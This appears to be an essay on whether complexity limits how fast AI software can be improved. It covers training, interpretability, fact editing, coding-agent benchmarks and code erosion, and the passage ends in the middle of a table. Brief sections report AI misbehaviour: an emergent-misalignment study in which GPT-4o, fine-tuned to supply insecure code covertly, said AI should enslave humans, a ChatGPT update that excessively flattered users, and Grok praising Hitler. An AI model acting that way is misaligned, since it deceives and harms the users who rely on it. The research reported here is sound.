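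Even a rough sense of direction helps a great deal in a complex system. In Fisher's model with *r*/*z* = 0.1, a designer whose change points within 60 degrees of the right direction closes at least 4.5 per cent of the gap to the best design, whether there are 10 traits or 1,000. With 1,000 traits, a randomly chosen direction would almost never fall within those 60 degrees.

Designers can also reduce the coupling, though McNerney's model doesn't allow for this. Koen Frenken, an economist commenting on the paper for MIT News, suggested that companies should spend research money on simplifying existing technologies so that people could learn faster how to improve them. A team that spent a year reducing a program's design complexity from 4 to 2 might have nothing to show its customers, but every later improvement would be easier.

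Gradient descent, the method that trains neural networks, finds a direction without any designer. It works a little like walking downhill in thick fog. The walker can't see the valley but can feel which way the ground slopes, and takes a small step that way before checking again. In a neural network, height corresponds to the model's error, and there is a separate direction for each weight. The training program calculates how much the error would change if each weight changed slightly, and then adjusts all the weights at once:

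$$w_{\text{new}} = w_{\text{old}} - \eta\,\nabla L(w_{\text{old}}).$$

Here *w* is the full list of weights, *L* is the error, ∇*L* is the list of slopes and *η* sets the step size. Finding the slopes by trial in a network with a billion weights would take a billion tests, each nudging one weight. The training program gets them all by working backwards through the network once, which takes only a few times as much computation as running the network forwards.

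On Fisher's landscape, the slope points straight at the best design. A step along it with *r*/*z* = 0.1 therefore closes 10 per cent of the gap however many traits there are, and Orr's cost of complexity disappears. The average blind trial of the same size closes about 1 per cent of the gap with 10 traits and about 0.008 per cent with 1,000, counting failed trials as no progress. Knowing the slope thus makes each step about ten times as productive with 10 traits and about 1,300 times as productive with 1,000.

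Real networks are harder to train because the steepest way down often doesn't point towards the lowest point. Suppose the error depends heavily on the sum of two weights and only slightly on their difference, so that the slope is a hundred times as steep in one direction as in the other. The steps have to be small enough not to overshoot on the steep slope. A step size that corrects the sum immediately may remove only 1 per cent of the remaining inaccuracy in the difference at each step, so halving that inaccuracy takes 69 steps. The slowdown comes from the coupling between the two weights, and a million uncoupled weights with equally steep slopes would be easier to train. Coupling can therefore slow gradient descent too, though far less than it slows blind search.

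Gradient descent also needs small changes in the system to produce small, predictable changes in the error. This is true of a model's weights but not of a program's text, where deleting one character can stop the whole program from working. Nobody can calculate the slope of the training code or the scaffold, so people and AI systems have to improve those layers by testing changes. Their guesses are much better than random, so the blind-search models underestimate how fast those layers can improve. The size of the underestimate depends on how well the programmer, human or AI, understands the code.

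## How complex present AI systems are, and where the complexity lies

The second premise of the complexity argument is that AI systems are simpler than human minds. In both cases, a fairly short set of instructions produces something enormous. The genome guides the growth of a brain with trillions of connections, and training code produces an AI system's weights. A fair comparison therefore matches the genome with the training code and the brain with the weights.

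### The size of a brain

Michael Nielsen estimates both sizes for the brain in *Is there a simple algorithm for intelligence?*, an appendix to his online textbook *Neural Networks and Deep Learning*. For the recipe, he starts with the roughly 125 million letters of DNA at which humans and chimpanzees differ. At two bits each, they come to 250 million bits. He assumes for the sake of argument that half of these concern the brain, which leaves 125 million bits, about as much information as 25 million words of English.

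For the finished brain, he assumes 100 trillion connections between neurons, each described by ten numbers. This comes to about 70 quadrillion bits, over half a billion times as many as in the recipe.

Both figures are very rough. Counting only the genetic differences between humans and chimpanzees assumes that the most important principles of human thought lie in those differences. Nielsen guesses that they do, but he admits that chimps are remarkable thinkers and that the key to intelligence might be something both species share. In that case the recipe could be much longer, up to the six billion bits of the whole genome.

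Nielsen's figure for the brain's wiring is probably too high. In 2015 Bartol, Sejnowski and colleagues measured connections in a rat's hippocampus and could distinguish about 26 different strengths, so recording the strength of one connection takes only 4.7 bits. At that rate, the strengths of all the connections in a human brain would take 470 trillion bits, about 1/150 of Nielsen's figure. A full description would also have to list which neurons connect to which, which takes several quadrillion more bits.

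### The size of an AI system

Karpathy's *microgpt* (2026) is a 200-line Python file that trains a small language model and then runs it. Karpathy says it contains the full algorithm and that "everything else is just efficiency". If a line has 40 characters and each character takes eight bits, the program is 64,000 bits long. By the same estimate, his nanochat, which has around 8,000 lines, is about 2.6 million bits long.

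Production code must do much more, such as dividing work among thousands of chips and recovering when some fail. NVIDIA's Megatron-LM, a widely used training framework, has on the order of 100,000 lines, or 32 million bits. It relies on PyTorch, a general deep-learning library with well over a million lines, or more than 320 million bits. Compression would shrink this code several times over, but it would shrink the genome too. The recipe for a leading AI model may therefore be about as long as Nielsen's recipe for the human brain.

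The weights take up far more space than the code. In July 2026, the Chinese company Moonshot AI announced on its Kimi website that its model Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion weights. Anyone can download them, so the model's size is public, unlike that of most leading American models. At 16 bits each, a common format in training, the weights take up 44.8 trillion bits.

| What is measured | Approximate size in bits |
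|---|---|
| microgpt, 200 lines | 64,000 |
| nanochat, 8,000 lines | 2.6 million |
| A training framework of 100,000 lines | 32 million |
| Genetic difference between human and chimp brains | 125 million |
| Whole human genome | 6 billion |
| A trillion weights at 16 bits each | 16 trillion |
| Kimi K3's weights at 16 bits each | 44.8 trillion |
| Strengths of a brain's connections at 4.7 bits each | 470 trillion |
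| Nielsen's figure for a brain's full wiring | 70 quadrillion |

A trillion 16-bit weights are about 4,400 times smaller than Nielsen's wiring figure and 500,000 times larger than the 100,000-line training framework. Kimi K3 is about 1,600 times smaller than the wiring figure, but only about ten times smaller than the lower estimate for connection strengths alone.

So the second premise is true of the finished products if "simpler" means a shorter description. It is also true if it means fewer parts, since the brain has about 36 connections for every weight in Kimi K3. An artificial neuron is also simpler than a biological one. It adds up its inputs and applies a simple function to the total. Beniaguev and colleagues found in 2021 that an artificial network needed five to eight layers to imitate one cortical neuron closely.

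AI models have fewer weights than the brain has connections, but this could change. The largest Chinese models before Kimi K3 had 1.6 trillion weights, according to *China's Moonshot unveils world's largest open AI model* (Chen, 2026). After about five more doublings, an AI model would have as many weights as the brain has connections. It would be odd if AI software suddenly became as hard to improve as a brain at that point.

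Size in bits also depends on choices that have little to do with how hard a model is to improve. Moonshot distributes Kimi K3's weights in a four-bit format, and they take up roughly 1.4 terabytes, according to Digital Trends' *China’s Moonshot just handed developers a near-frontier AI model to download*. That is a quarter of the 16-bit size, but nobody would expect the smaller file to be four times as easy to improve.

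### Nielsen's thousand lines

Nielsen hoped intelligence would turn out to have a simple algorithm, but he didn't believe anyone would ever find a program of up to a thousand lines that implements AI. Karpathy's 200-line program may seem to prove him wrong.

Those 200 lines produce a model with 4,192 weights that generates plausible names. MarketNews, which republished Karpathy's post, reports that training takes about a minute on a laptop and cuts the loss from about 3.3 to 2.37. A program guessing evenly among the 26 letters and an end-of-name marker would have a loss of ln 27, or about 3.3. The trained model's loss is equivalent to guessing evenly among about 11 options. To get from this model to ChatGPT, engineers need billions of weights, trillions of tokens of text, faster code and further training in how to behave.

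The training text matters most for Nielsen's guess. A short program can describe a large model completely only if the training data come with it. DeepMind's Chinchilla, for example, was trained on 1.4 trillion tokens. If a token is about four letters and each letter of English carries about one bit, as Nielsen assumes, the text contains 5.6 trillion bits. Chinchilla's 70 billion weights take only 1.1 trillion bits at 16 bits each, so the program and data together are longer than the model.

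A short training program therefore shows that nobody has to write an AI's complexity by hand, but it doesn't show that the trained AI is simple. The same is true of a short program that runs a model. Carlini's *chat gpt 2 in c* runs OpenAI's GPT-2 with about 3,000 bytes of code, but it has to load the weights from a separate file. Even for the smallest version of GPT-2, that file is more than 100,000 times as long as the program.

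Strictly speaking, Nielsen was right, since no thousand-line program is intelligent without a huge amount of data. But he expected the algorithm itself to be longer than it has turned out. His wider hope, that a few general principles can produce a great deal of ability, looks much more plausible now than when he wrote.

People also need more than their genetic recipe, because a child has to grow up somewhere and learn. Some evidence suggests that brains also rely on a general learning method. Nielsen describes an experiment from 2000 in which Mriganka Sur's team rerouted signals from newborn ferrets' eyes to the part of the brain that normally handles hearing. That area developed a rough version of the map found in a normal visual cortex, and the ferrets could respond to flashes of light. The AI researcher Marvin Minsky thought instead that intelligence came from many very different mechanisms,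 and he pointed to the brain's hundreds of distinct regions. Nielsen replies that these regions could still follow common principles.

### Reading the weights

How hard a model's weights are to improve may depend partly on whether anyone can understand them. Researchers first hoped that each artificial neuron would represent one concept, but many neurons seemed to respond to unrelated things. A popular theory was that models represent each concept as a pattern of activity across many neurons, and use the same neurons for several concepts.

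A *sparse autoencoder* is a second, smaller network trained to separate these patterns. It learns a long list of "features" and is trained to reconstruct the model's activity at each moment using only a few of them. In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) applied the method to the middle layer of Claude 3 Sonnet, then one of Anthropic's commercial models. They trained three autoencoders, with about 1 million, 4 million and 34 million features. Fewer than 300 features were active on an average token, and these features together accounted for at least 65 per cent of the variation in the layer's activity.

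Many of the features matched recognisable concepts. One responded to the Golden Gate Bridge in several languages and in pictures, and others responded to errors in code or to deception. By turning a feature up, the researchers could also edit the model's behaviour in the expected way without changing its weights.

The list of features was incomplete, though, and a larger autoencoder did not add working features in proportion to its size. The largest had 32 times as many features as the smallest but only about 11 times as many working ones, because 65 per cent of its features never became active in a sample of ten million tokens, compared with 2 per cent in the smallest. Templeton and colleagues also had no rigorous way to check whether the features matched what the model was computing.

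Later results were disappointing. Astral Codex Ten's *God Help Us, Let’s Try To Learn About Mechanistic Interpretability Techniques* recounts that different teams got different maps of the same model. A feature that seemed to mean "God" could turn out to respond to any vaguely religious text, or to text with no obvious connection. When researchers tried using the maps for practical tasks such as lie detection, simpler methods generally did as well or better.

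In October 2026 Nick Cammarata, a researcher at the start-up Goodfire, argued that neurons had been readable all along. His best-known example is a neuron in an old image model that responded to both cats' faces and the fronts of cars. Cammarata thinks the neuron detects pointed, V-like shapes, whereas researchers had treated it as proof that models mix concepts arbitrarily.

Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all* reports that in 2023 Cammarata could interpret only 1.7 per cent of the 307,200 neurons in GPT-2 XL, the largest version of GPT-2. He now estimates that about 70 per cent of 500 randomly sampled neurons have one main meaning. For Qwen3-32B, a newer model, his estimate is roughly 90 per cent, counting a neuron's positive and negative activity separately. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz points out in *I Can See Everything* that the 1.7 and 90 per cent figures aren't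 directly comparable. The newer audit is also preliminary, and Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind thinks Cammarata's standard for a single meaning is too loose, according to IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean'*.

Other work partly supports Cammarata. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) found that individual neurons describe a model's activity about as compactly as sparse autoencoder features do.

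Nanda's other objection matters more for the complexity argument. He worries that a neuron with an innocent meaning could do something quite different in combination with another neuron. Even if researchers understood each of the 307,200 neurons in GPT-2 XL individually, they would still have to consider this kind of coupling in 47 billion pairs, and in larger groups as well. Understanding individual neurons is progress, but it isn't enough to predict what else will change when an engineer alters one.

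Two leading laboratories have for now lowered their ambitions for understanding AI models. Google DeepMind's interpretability team described its turn away from full reverse-engineering in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (December 2025). Lindsey (2026) reported a similar change at Anthropic in *Interpretability team priorities update*. His team used to aim mainly to fully understand the mechanisms inside models, but now concentrates on safety work that could produce useful results within 18 months, such as finding out why a model misbehaved and detecting bad intentions that it hasn't written down. These tools help people notice problems in a model's weights, but they don't yet let anyone edit the weights the way a programmer edits code.

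### Changing one fact

Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, tried to change single facts inside the model GPT-2 XL. To find where a fact is stored, they gave the model a prompt, such as one asking where the Space Needle is, scrambled the model's internal representation of the name, and then restored the original activity one piece at a time. Restoring certain middle layers often brought back the right answer. They then calculated a change to one of those layers that would make the model give a different answer, a method they called ROME.

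The method performed well in the researchers' own tests. After an edit, the model always gave the new fact a higher probability than the old one, and it did so in 96 per cent of tests with a reworded prompt. The researchers also tested related facts that an edit should leave unchanged, such as the Louvre being in Paris when the edit moves the Eiffel Tower to Rome. The model got 75 per cent of these right, compared with 78 per cent before the edit. After ordinary fine-tuning (further training on a small set of examples), the figure was 40 per cent.

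ROME's edits are precise, but a typical one slightly adjusts nearly all of the roughly ten million weights in the layer it changes in GPT-2 XL. Those weights also help store many other facts, so the edit is less isolated than changing one line in a database.

Changing one fact in a model should also change its answers about related facts. If an edit gives somebody a different mother, the model's answers about that person's grandmother and siblings should change too. Cohen, Biran and colleagues (2023) tested this with 5,000 edits in *Evaluating the Ripple Effects of Knowledge Editing in Language Models*. The editing methods often failed to update the related facts. Stating the new fact in the prompt, which changes the scaffold, worked better on this test than changing the weights.

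Edits also interfere with one another. Gupta, Rao and Anumanchipalli found in 2024 that as they made more edits to the same model, it gradually lost earlier edits and got worse at other tasks. Eventually a single edit could cripple it. Other researchers found a few cases where the first ROME edit made a model collapse. They traced most of the problem to an inconsistency in how the program calculated the edit, and a simple correction fixed it.

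Knowing where a model stores a fact may not help engineers edit it. Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023), in *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, found that the layers where a fact seemed to be stored were often not the best ones to edit. This weakens the idea that engineers will improve weights by interpreting them first, but it also means that an edit can succeed without a correct theory of the model.

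### Changing one habit

Most developers change weights through training instead, and training on a narrow task can have surprisingly broad effects. In *Emergent Misalignment*, Betley, Tan and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 examples in which a user asks for help with code and the assistant supplies insecure code without saying so. The examples contained nothing about ethics or politics.

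The resulting model wrote insecure code, as expected. But when the researchers asked it unrelated questions, such as what it would do as ruler of the world, it also gave malicious answers, some of which said that AI should enslave humans. On eight selected questions, it gave such malicious answers about 20 per cent of the time, while the original GPT-4o never did.

The researchers then trained another copy on the same kind of insecure code, but changed the requests so that the user wanted the code for a computer security class. That copy almost never gave malicious answers, so the code itself wasn't the cause. The most natural explanation is that the first model had learned something like "the assistant is harmful", which affects far more than programming.

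This is strong evidence of coupling, and OpenAI researchers reported a possible mechanism in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025). They used a sparse autoencoder to compare models before and after such training. One feature, linked to morally dubious characters in the original training text, had become much more active, and turning it up or down changed how badly the model behaved. Further training on a few hundred harmless examples largely restored good behaviour.

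Coupling can also help developers improve a model. When OpenAI trained its InstructGPT models to follow instructions in 2022, most of the examples were in English, but the models also got better at following instructions in other languages. If every skill in a model were independent, developers would have to train each one separately. Coupling only slows progress in McNerney's model, where changes are random, but training can improve several skills at once, though developers often can't predict which ones.

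### "Changing anything changes everything"

The training code is easy to read and edit, but every edit affects the model through the weights. In *Hidden Technical Debt in Machine Learning Systems* (2015), Sculley, Holt and colleagues at Google summed up the consequences as "changing anything changes everything".

Suppose a model predicts house prices from floor area and the number of bedrooms. Large houses tend to have more bedrooms, so the model relies partly on each. If someone starts measuring floor area more accurately and retrains the model, it will rely more on area and less on bedrooms, even though the bedroom data hasn't changed. Sculley and colleagues argued that changing the training settings, the choice of data or nearly anything else has similar side effects.

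They also described how improvement can get stuck. A team with a working model may build a second model that corrects the first one's mistakes for a slightly different purpose. If another team later improves the first model, the second may start correcting mistakes that no longer happen, making the whole system worse. Enough corrections of this kind produce what they called an "improvement deadlock".

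Sculley and colleagues wrote before large language models, but more recent systems have similar problems. In April 2025 an update to ChatGPT made it flatter users excessively. Goodfire's *On Optimism for Interpretability* notes that OpenAI tested the update before release but learned of the problem from users. OpenAI explained the following month that it had combined several changes, including better use of user feedback and fresher data. Each had looked beneficial on its own, but together they may have caused the flattery. Checking every combination is rarely practical, because ten possible changes can be combined in 1,024 ways and a laboratory can't train a large model for each.

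A small edit to the scaffold can also have large effects. In July 2025 Elon Musk's company xAI changed the instructions for its chatbot Grok on the social network X, telling it not to be afraid of offending people and to match the tone of the posts it was answering. Grok was soon praising Hitler. xAI removed the instructions after 16 hours and said the underlying model hadn't caused the behavior.

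Engineers can sometimes make parts of the training recipe less dependent on each other. The best settings for training a small network normally differ from the best settings for a large one, which makes small experiments less useful. In *Tensor Programs V*, Yang, Hu and colleagues (2022) used theory to find a way to set up networks so that many of the best settings stay roughly the same as the network grows, which makes small experiments more informative. They tuned a model with 40 million weights and used the same settings for one with 6.7 billion. The larger model beat the published results of the GPT-3 model of that size, and the tuning took only 7 per cent as much compute as the training run.

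The second premise is well supported as a claim about size, but it remains a guess as a claim about coupling, because nobody has measured coupling in brains and AI systems on the same scale. Brains have some modularity, since an injury can take away a person's ability to recognise faces and leave most other abilities intact. Kimi K3 looks modular too, because each token passes through only 16 of its 896 routed "experts", which are separate blocks of weights. But the experts are trained together and feed into the same later layers, so replacing one may affect the others.

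## How well AI handles complex software, and what it does to that software's complexity

If complexity makes software hard to improve, AI should do worse on large, tangled programs than on small, tidy ones. Researchers can check this with coding agents, which are language models with a scaffold that lets them read, write, run and test code. They can also check whether the agents tangle programs while improving them, which would make the next improvement harder.

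### Do agents fail more on larger software?

For several years the standard test for coding agents was SWE-bench, which gives an agent a real problem from one of 12 open-source Python projects and runs hidden tests on its solution. The tasks are small. A correct solution changes 1.7 files and 33 lines on average, according to Snowflake's *Benchmarking Coding Agents at Scale*.

In February 2026 OpenAI said that SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 of these tasks that people had reviewed, had lost its value. Epoch AI recounts that models had seen some of the problems in training, and that many of the tests OpenAI audited rejected correct solutions. Memory could therefore raise a model's score, and faulty tests could lower it. Scale Labs' *SWE-Bench Pro* used more complex programs that models were less likely to have trained on. The best models at its launch solved around 23 per cent of its tasks,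 compared with over 70 per cent on Verified. Complexity probably explains some of that gap, but nobody can say how much, because memory may have inflated the older scores.

Snowflake, a data company, built a test for AI agents from its own private code. Its main codebase has 17 million lines, not counting tests, which is 39 times as many as the average SWE-bench project. The average solution changes 4 files and 262 lines. The best agent, running Anthropic's Opus 5, solved 62 of the 65 tasks at least once in three attempts.

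The codebase's size alone was not much of an obstacle for this agent. It didn't have to read all 17 million lines, because it could search for the code its change would affect. If that code is in four files, the agent can ignore most of the other 63,000.

Coupling may matter more than size. Agents succeeded in 80 per cent of attempts to change Java code alone, but only 55 per cent of attempts at changes that spanned Java and C++, where the two halves have to fit together. This agrees with McNerney's model, in which a design's long-run rate of improvement depends on the coupling between its parts, not on how many parts it has. But only two of the 65 tasks seem to span both languages, so the evidence is weak.

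*FrontierCode 2.0*, released in October 2026 by Cognition, which makes the coding agent Devin, is a more demanding test. It measures whether a project's maintainers, the people who decide which changes go into the software, would accept an agent's work. According to Cognition's *Introducing FrontierCode*, more than 20 maintainers wrote the tasks and spent over 40 hours on each. Compared with version 1.1, the model solutions in version 2.0 change 67 per cent more files and 89 per cent more lines, in codebases that are 25 per cent larger.

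| Model | FrontierCode 1.1 | FrontierCode 2.0 | Share of score kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 54.6% | 45.5% | 83% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 53.3% | 42.8% | 80% |
| Grok 4.7 | 47.6% | 28.6% | 60% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 47.5% | 26.3% | 55% |
| Kimi K3 | 44.2% | 17.7% | 40% |

All the models scored lower on the harder version, but the best ones dropped much less. This fits Tomasik's view that the difficulty of improving a system depends on how capable the improver is. It also means a fixed amount of complexity becomes less of an obstacle as models get better. In November 2026 Anthropic reported that Claude Fable 5.2 scored 49.1 per cent, the highest in its comparison.

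Cognition also made the grading stricter, so the larger tasks aren't the only reason for the lower scores. Version 2.0 has 43 per cent more "blocking" criteria, and a solution that fails any of these scores zero. Some criteria test whether an agent notices connections that nobody has pointed out. For example, if the user reports a bug in one part of a program and a similar part has the same bug, the agent should fix both.

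Longer tasks are harder for agents too, but agents are quickly getting better at them. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* estimates how often agents complete the company's research tasks on their own. Between March and October 2026, their success rate rose from 23 to 46 per cent on tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13 to 35 per cent on tasks of four to eight hours. The October agents therefore did better on the longer tasks than the March agents had on tasks half as long.

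Developers also use agents on large projects. *Agentic Much?* (2026), a study of agent adoption on the code-sharing site GitHub, found signs of agent use in about 7 per cent of the smallest projects and 15 to 16 per cent of those with more than 44,000 lines. Large projects also have more people who might try an agent, so the higher rate shows only that developers find agents worth trying there.

### Does messy code stop an agent?

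Benchmarks usually compare different programs, which differ in many ways besides complexity. *Does Code Cleanliness Affect Coding Agents?* (Trivedi and Schmitt, 2026) compared tidy and messy versions of the same program. AI agents made three tidy projects messier, for example by duplicating logic and merging short functions into long ones, and other agents cleaned up three messy projects. Both versions of each project behaved identically and had the same overall architecture. Claude Code, running Claude Sonnet 4.6, then attempted 33 tasks ten times in each version, for 660 trials in total.

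The agent was equally successful in tidy and messy code, but in tidy code it used 7 to 8 per cent fewer tokens and made 34 per cent fewer returns to files it had already edited. Trivedi and Schmitt work for SonarSource, which sells the tool they used to measure tidiness, so they had no obvious reason to play down the effect of tidiness. Their experiment provides less evidence about coupling between the main parts of a program, because the architecture stayed the same.

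Other researchers have found that messy code does cause failures. In *Code for Machines, Not Just Humans* (2026), Borg, Tornhill and colleagues asked AI to reorganise 5,000 Python files from programming competitions without changing what the code did (refactoring). The AI more often preserved the code's behaviour in files that scored well on CodeHealth, a measure of how easy code is for people to maintain. *Code Health in LLM-Based Test Generation* (2026) found a similar pattern when a smaller model, Qwen3-Coder-30B, wrote tests for existing code.

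The test-writing model had only one attempt at each task, whereas Claude Code could run a program, see what went wrong and try again. This might explain the difference, because an agent that can correct its mistakes may succeed where it would otherwise have failed, at a slightly higher cost. *CodeHealth Predicts the Token Cost of Agentic Code Review* (2026) links less maintainable code to higher token costs in agents' reviews of 465 agent-written changes. But its main analysis didn't adjust for the size of the files the agents had to read, and long files take more tokens to read regardless of how maintainable they are.

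### The trials with experienced developers

In 2025 the strongest evidence that AI struggled with complex software came from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. For *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (2025), Becker, Rush and colleagues recruited 16 developers with years of experience on large open-source projects. The developers listed 246 real tasks, and the researchers randomly chose which ones they could use AI for. Most of the developers chose the code editor Cursor with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet, according to Davison's *Does AI really make coding faster?*.

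Using AI made the developers 19 per cent slower. They had expected it to make them 24 per cent faster, and afterwards they still thought it had made them 20 per cent faster. The trial was small, and the 95 per cent confidence interval for the slowdown ran from about 2 per cent to about 40 per cent.

METR (2026) started a larger trial with newer tools in August 2025, but many developers no longer wanted to work without AI. Some refused to take part, and the blogger Dubach reports that 30 to 50 per cent of participants held back some tasks for the same reason. Among the 57 developers who took part, those from the first trial took an estimated 18 per cent less time with AI, and new recruits took 4 per cent less. Both confidence intervals extended to a 9 per cent slowdown.

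METR called the new data unreliable because the missing developers and tasks were probably the ones that AI helped most. Birchtree's *An update from the study that said devs were actually slower* quotes METR's view that developers were likely to be "more sped up from AI tools now" than a year earlier. The first result is still good evidence about early-2025 tools used by people who knew their code extremely well. Neither trial compared simple programs with complex ones, so the trials can't show how much of the difficulty came from complexity.

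### When a computer can check the answer

AI agents have done much better on some very complicated programs. Since early 2026, hobbyists have used agents to decompile video games, which means reconstructing readable source code from a finished game. In the strictest form, "matching" decompilation, the new source code must compile to exactly the same machine code as the original.

Fans began decompiling Nintendo's 2001 fighting game *Super Smash Bros. Melee* in July 2020, working through 3.88 megabytes of machine code largely by hand. They finished more than six years later with the help of OpenAI's Astra, as the Russian gaming site PlayGround.ru reported in *Исходный код культового файтинга Super Smash Bros. Melee полностью декомпилировали*. One developer said Astra took a day on problems that had taken specialists months.

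According to Tom's Hardware's *Game decompilation hub freezes leaderboard*, AI decompilation results were mixed until Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 appeared in early 2026. Even those models needed a lot of human clean-up and cost too much for what they produced. GPT-6 Astra was cheaper, stayed on task for longer and wrote more natural code.

Matching decompilation suits AI unusually well because a computer can compare every attempt with the original. People also usually match one function (a small named piece of a program) at a time, and once a function matches, work on other functions rarely spoils it. A whole game may be enormous, but the work consists of many small, mostly independent tasks.

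In October 2026, 404 Media reported that mostly functional AI-written clones of Adobe and Microsoft Office products had appeared. Tomasik had used Office to illustrate how many developers a complex system can need, so these clones are evidence against his estimate of the labour involved. But someone cloning Office can keep checking the copy against the original, which the developers of the next version of Office can't do. Tomasik attributes the same advantage to companies chasing a market leader.

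Mathematical proofs offer another way to check software. In a project announced in October 2026, Anthropic and the verification company Theorem had Claude prove security properties of 123 open-source libraries. The Ukrainian news site РБК-Украина described the method in *Скрытые ошибки в ПО*. Claude started from existing "fuzz" tests, which run a program on varied inputs to see whether it crashes. It turned these tests into precise mathematical statements and wrote proofs covering 239 entry points into the libraries. A separate program called Rocq checked the proofs.

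A fuzz test can try only some of the possible inputs, whereas a proof covers all the inputs its statement describes. The project found bugs that ordinary testing had missed for years, including one in an image decoder that appeared only with about 64 megabytes of input. Anthropic notes that such verification used to take years of expert work. Verifying the core of the seL4 operating system took 20 person-years.

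Kleppmann (2025) argues in *Prediction* that AI is well suited to writing proofs because a proof checker will reject any nonsense a language model writes, and the model can then try again. The checker is a small program, so people can trust it without having to trust the model or understand every step of the proof.

Size is even less of a problem when a checker can verify each part. Anthropic's research model took 11 days to write a computer-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, according to TechRadar's *Anthropic 'formalizes' Fermat's Last Theorem like never before using Claude*. The proof has 13 million lines and about 29,500 intermediate theorems. Proofs like this avoid much of the coupling that makes other software hard to change, because a later theorem relies only on what an earlier one states. A mathematician can therefore replace a clumsy proof without changing anything that depends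 on it. Changing a definition would be harder, because it could affect thousands of theorems.

Software can pass an exact check and still be hard to improve. Tom's Hardware reports that unguided models can write code that compiles correctly but looks nothing like what the original developers would have written. Anyone with an AI subscription can now quickly port a game to a new machine, but VGC's *One of the biggest game decompilation sites is closing* explains that such ports work only at a basic level and don't let people add new features. The security proofs cover only particular properties of single-threaded programs in a simulated environment, and a program can be free of the crashes they rule out but very hard to extend.

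### Hanson on brains, programs and rot

In *How Does Brain Code Differ?*, a post on Overcoming Bias, Hanson treats the structures in a brain as a kind of code and compares them with the code people write. He thinks brains are less modular than ordinary software, with dense connections everywhere, but better organised. He also thinks they "rot" more slowly, so they stay useful for longer. People become less mentally flexible with age, but Hanson sees little sign of rot in the older, evolved systems that people use to learn.

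He attributes this to the different limits on evolution and programmers. A programmer who needs something new can open a blank file and start typing. The result is often modular, because the programmer avoids connecting it to too much else, but not very well organised, because finding the best design takes time. People then patch the program for years, until writing a new one is easier.

Evolution never separated the brain's software from its hardware, so it couldn't add a new ability by writing new software from scratch. It had to grow more brain tissue, which uses a lot of energy, get rid of an old ability, or organise what was already there more efficiently. Reorganising was extremely slow, but it eventually produced general-purpose systems.

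Hanson's theory fits the idea that coupling makes a system hard to improve, but it also suggests that a tangled system can be very capable. He describes the brain's code as hard to understand and modify, yet unusually powerful at broad tasks that change little over time. He expects ordinary software to have the advantage on problems that change quickly, because people would soon need new code anyway.

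Hanson then predicts that code written by other code will be even more modular than human code, less well organised, and quicker to rot. His reasons are that a program can write code much faster than a person, has plenty of empty memory to fill, and understands less about how everything should fit together. His example is a compiler. When programmers change a program's source code, they run the compiler again and replace the old machine code instead of editing it to match.

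A reader of the post agreed and gave examples, such as code that a program generates from a database's layout. This code goes out of date whenever the layout changes, so programmers regenerate it and rarely edit it by hand.

Language models do not fit this theory neatly, because Hanson was thinking of programs that people had written, and nobody writes a model's weights. Training has to fit a huge range of abilities into a limited number of weights, which resembles the pressure that Hanson thinks made brains well organised. If that pressure matters as much as he suggests, code by language models might rot more slowly than his prediction implies. Testing this would require evidence from code that language models have written.

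### What AI does to code over time

In *Speed at the Cost of Quality*, He, Miller and colleagues (2025) compared how 806 open-source projects changed after adopting Cursor, mostly between August 2024 and March 2025, with how 1,380 similar projects that did not adopt it changed over the same period. This is more informative than a before-and-after comparison because it allows for trends that affected all the projects.

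In the first month after adopting Cursor, developers added three to five times as much code as they otherwise would have. The gain disappeared after two months. The projects' total complexity rose by about 42 per cent and stayed higher, while warnings from an automatic code checker rose by 30 per cent.

Much of the extra complexity came from the projects having more code. When the researchers took size into account, Cursor was associated with about 9 per cent more complexity, down from 42 per cent. This smaller effect still supports the idea that AI-written code was unnecessarily complicated.

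Growing complexity probably doesn't explain why the speed gain disappeared, either. The researchers' model suggests that complexity slows later work, but it would have had to increase about threefold to cancel out Cursor's benefit. They think some developers probably got frustrated and stopped using Cursor. Projects where developers were still updating their Cursor settings continued to add code faster.

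*Echoes of AI* (2025), a randomised experiment from the same period, found no sign of code rot. Some of its 151 participants, nearly all of them professional developers, wrote programs, either with AI help or without it. Others then extended those programs without AI. They took about as long with both kinds of program and produced code of similar quality. However, each program went through only one round of changes, and rot takes time to build up.

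Orlanski, Roy and colleagues (2026), in *SlopCodeBench*, tested longer sequences of changes by giving coding agents 36 projects and asking them to add features in stages, always building on their own earlier code. In one project, an agent first writes a program that searches Python files for text. The program later has to support other languages and search for patterns in the structure of the code. An agent that initially assumes every file will be in Python will have a lot to rewrite.

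The researchers tested 15 models, and none completed a whole project without errors. The best, GPT-5.5, passed every test at 14.8 per cent of the 196 stages. This standard is strict because each stage repeats the tests from all earlier stages, so one early mistake can make a model fail every later stage. When only the tests of a stage's main features counted, GPT-5.5 passed 66.8 per cent.

To measure rot, the researchers calculated how much of a program's complexity was in functions that were already complicated, and called this share "erosion". They gave each function a complexity mass of

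$$\text{mass} = CC \times \sqrt{\text{lines of code}},$$

where *CC* counts the separate paths through the function. Functions with a *CC* above 10 count as complicated. For example, a program might have three short functions of 16 lines with a *CC* of 5, and one function of 100 lines with a *CC* of 30. The short functions have a mass of 20 each and the long one has a mass of 300, so erosion is 300/360, or 83 per cent.

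Erosion increased in 77 per cent of the agents' attempts. The agents often added new logic to an existing function instead of creating a separate one. On one project, Claude Opus 4.7 expanded the program's main function from 38 lines to 240 over eight stages. Duplicated code also grew by 96 per cent on average across the test.

The researchers compared this with 473 Python projects on GitHub, where erosion increased in 53 per cent of cases. The agents' code had an average erosion of 0.68, twice the GitHub average of 0.34. This comparison may be somewhat unfair to the agents, because each stage required a substantial new feature, whereas a single saved change to a GitHub project may alter only a few lines. The agents also received no code review, and their standard instructions didn't require tidy code.

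For three models, the researchers also tried instructions that listed bad habits to avoid.

| Model | Erosion, standard instructions | Erosion, tidy-code instructions | Stages passed, standard | Stages passed, tidy-code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
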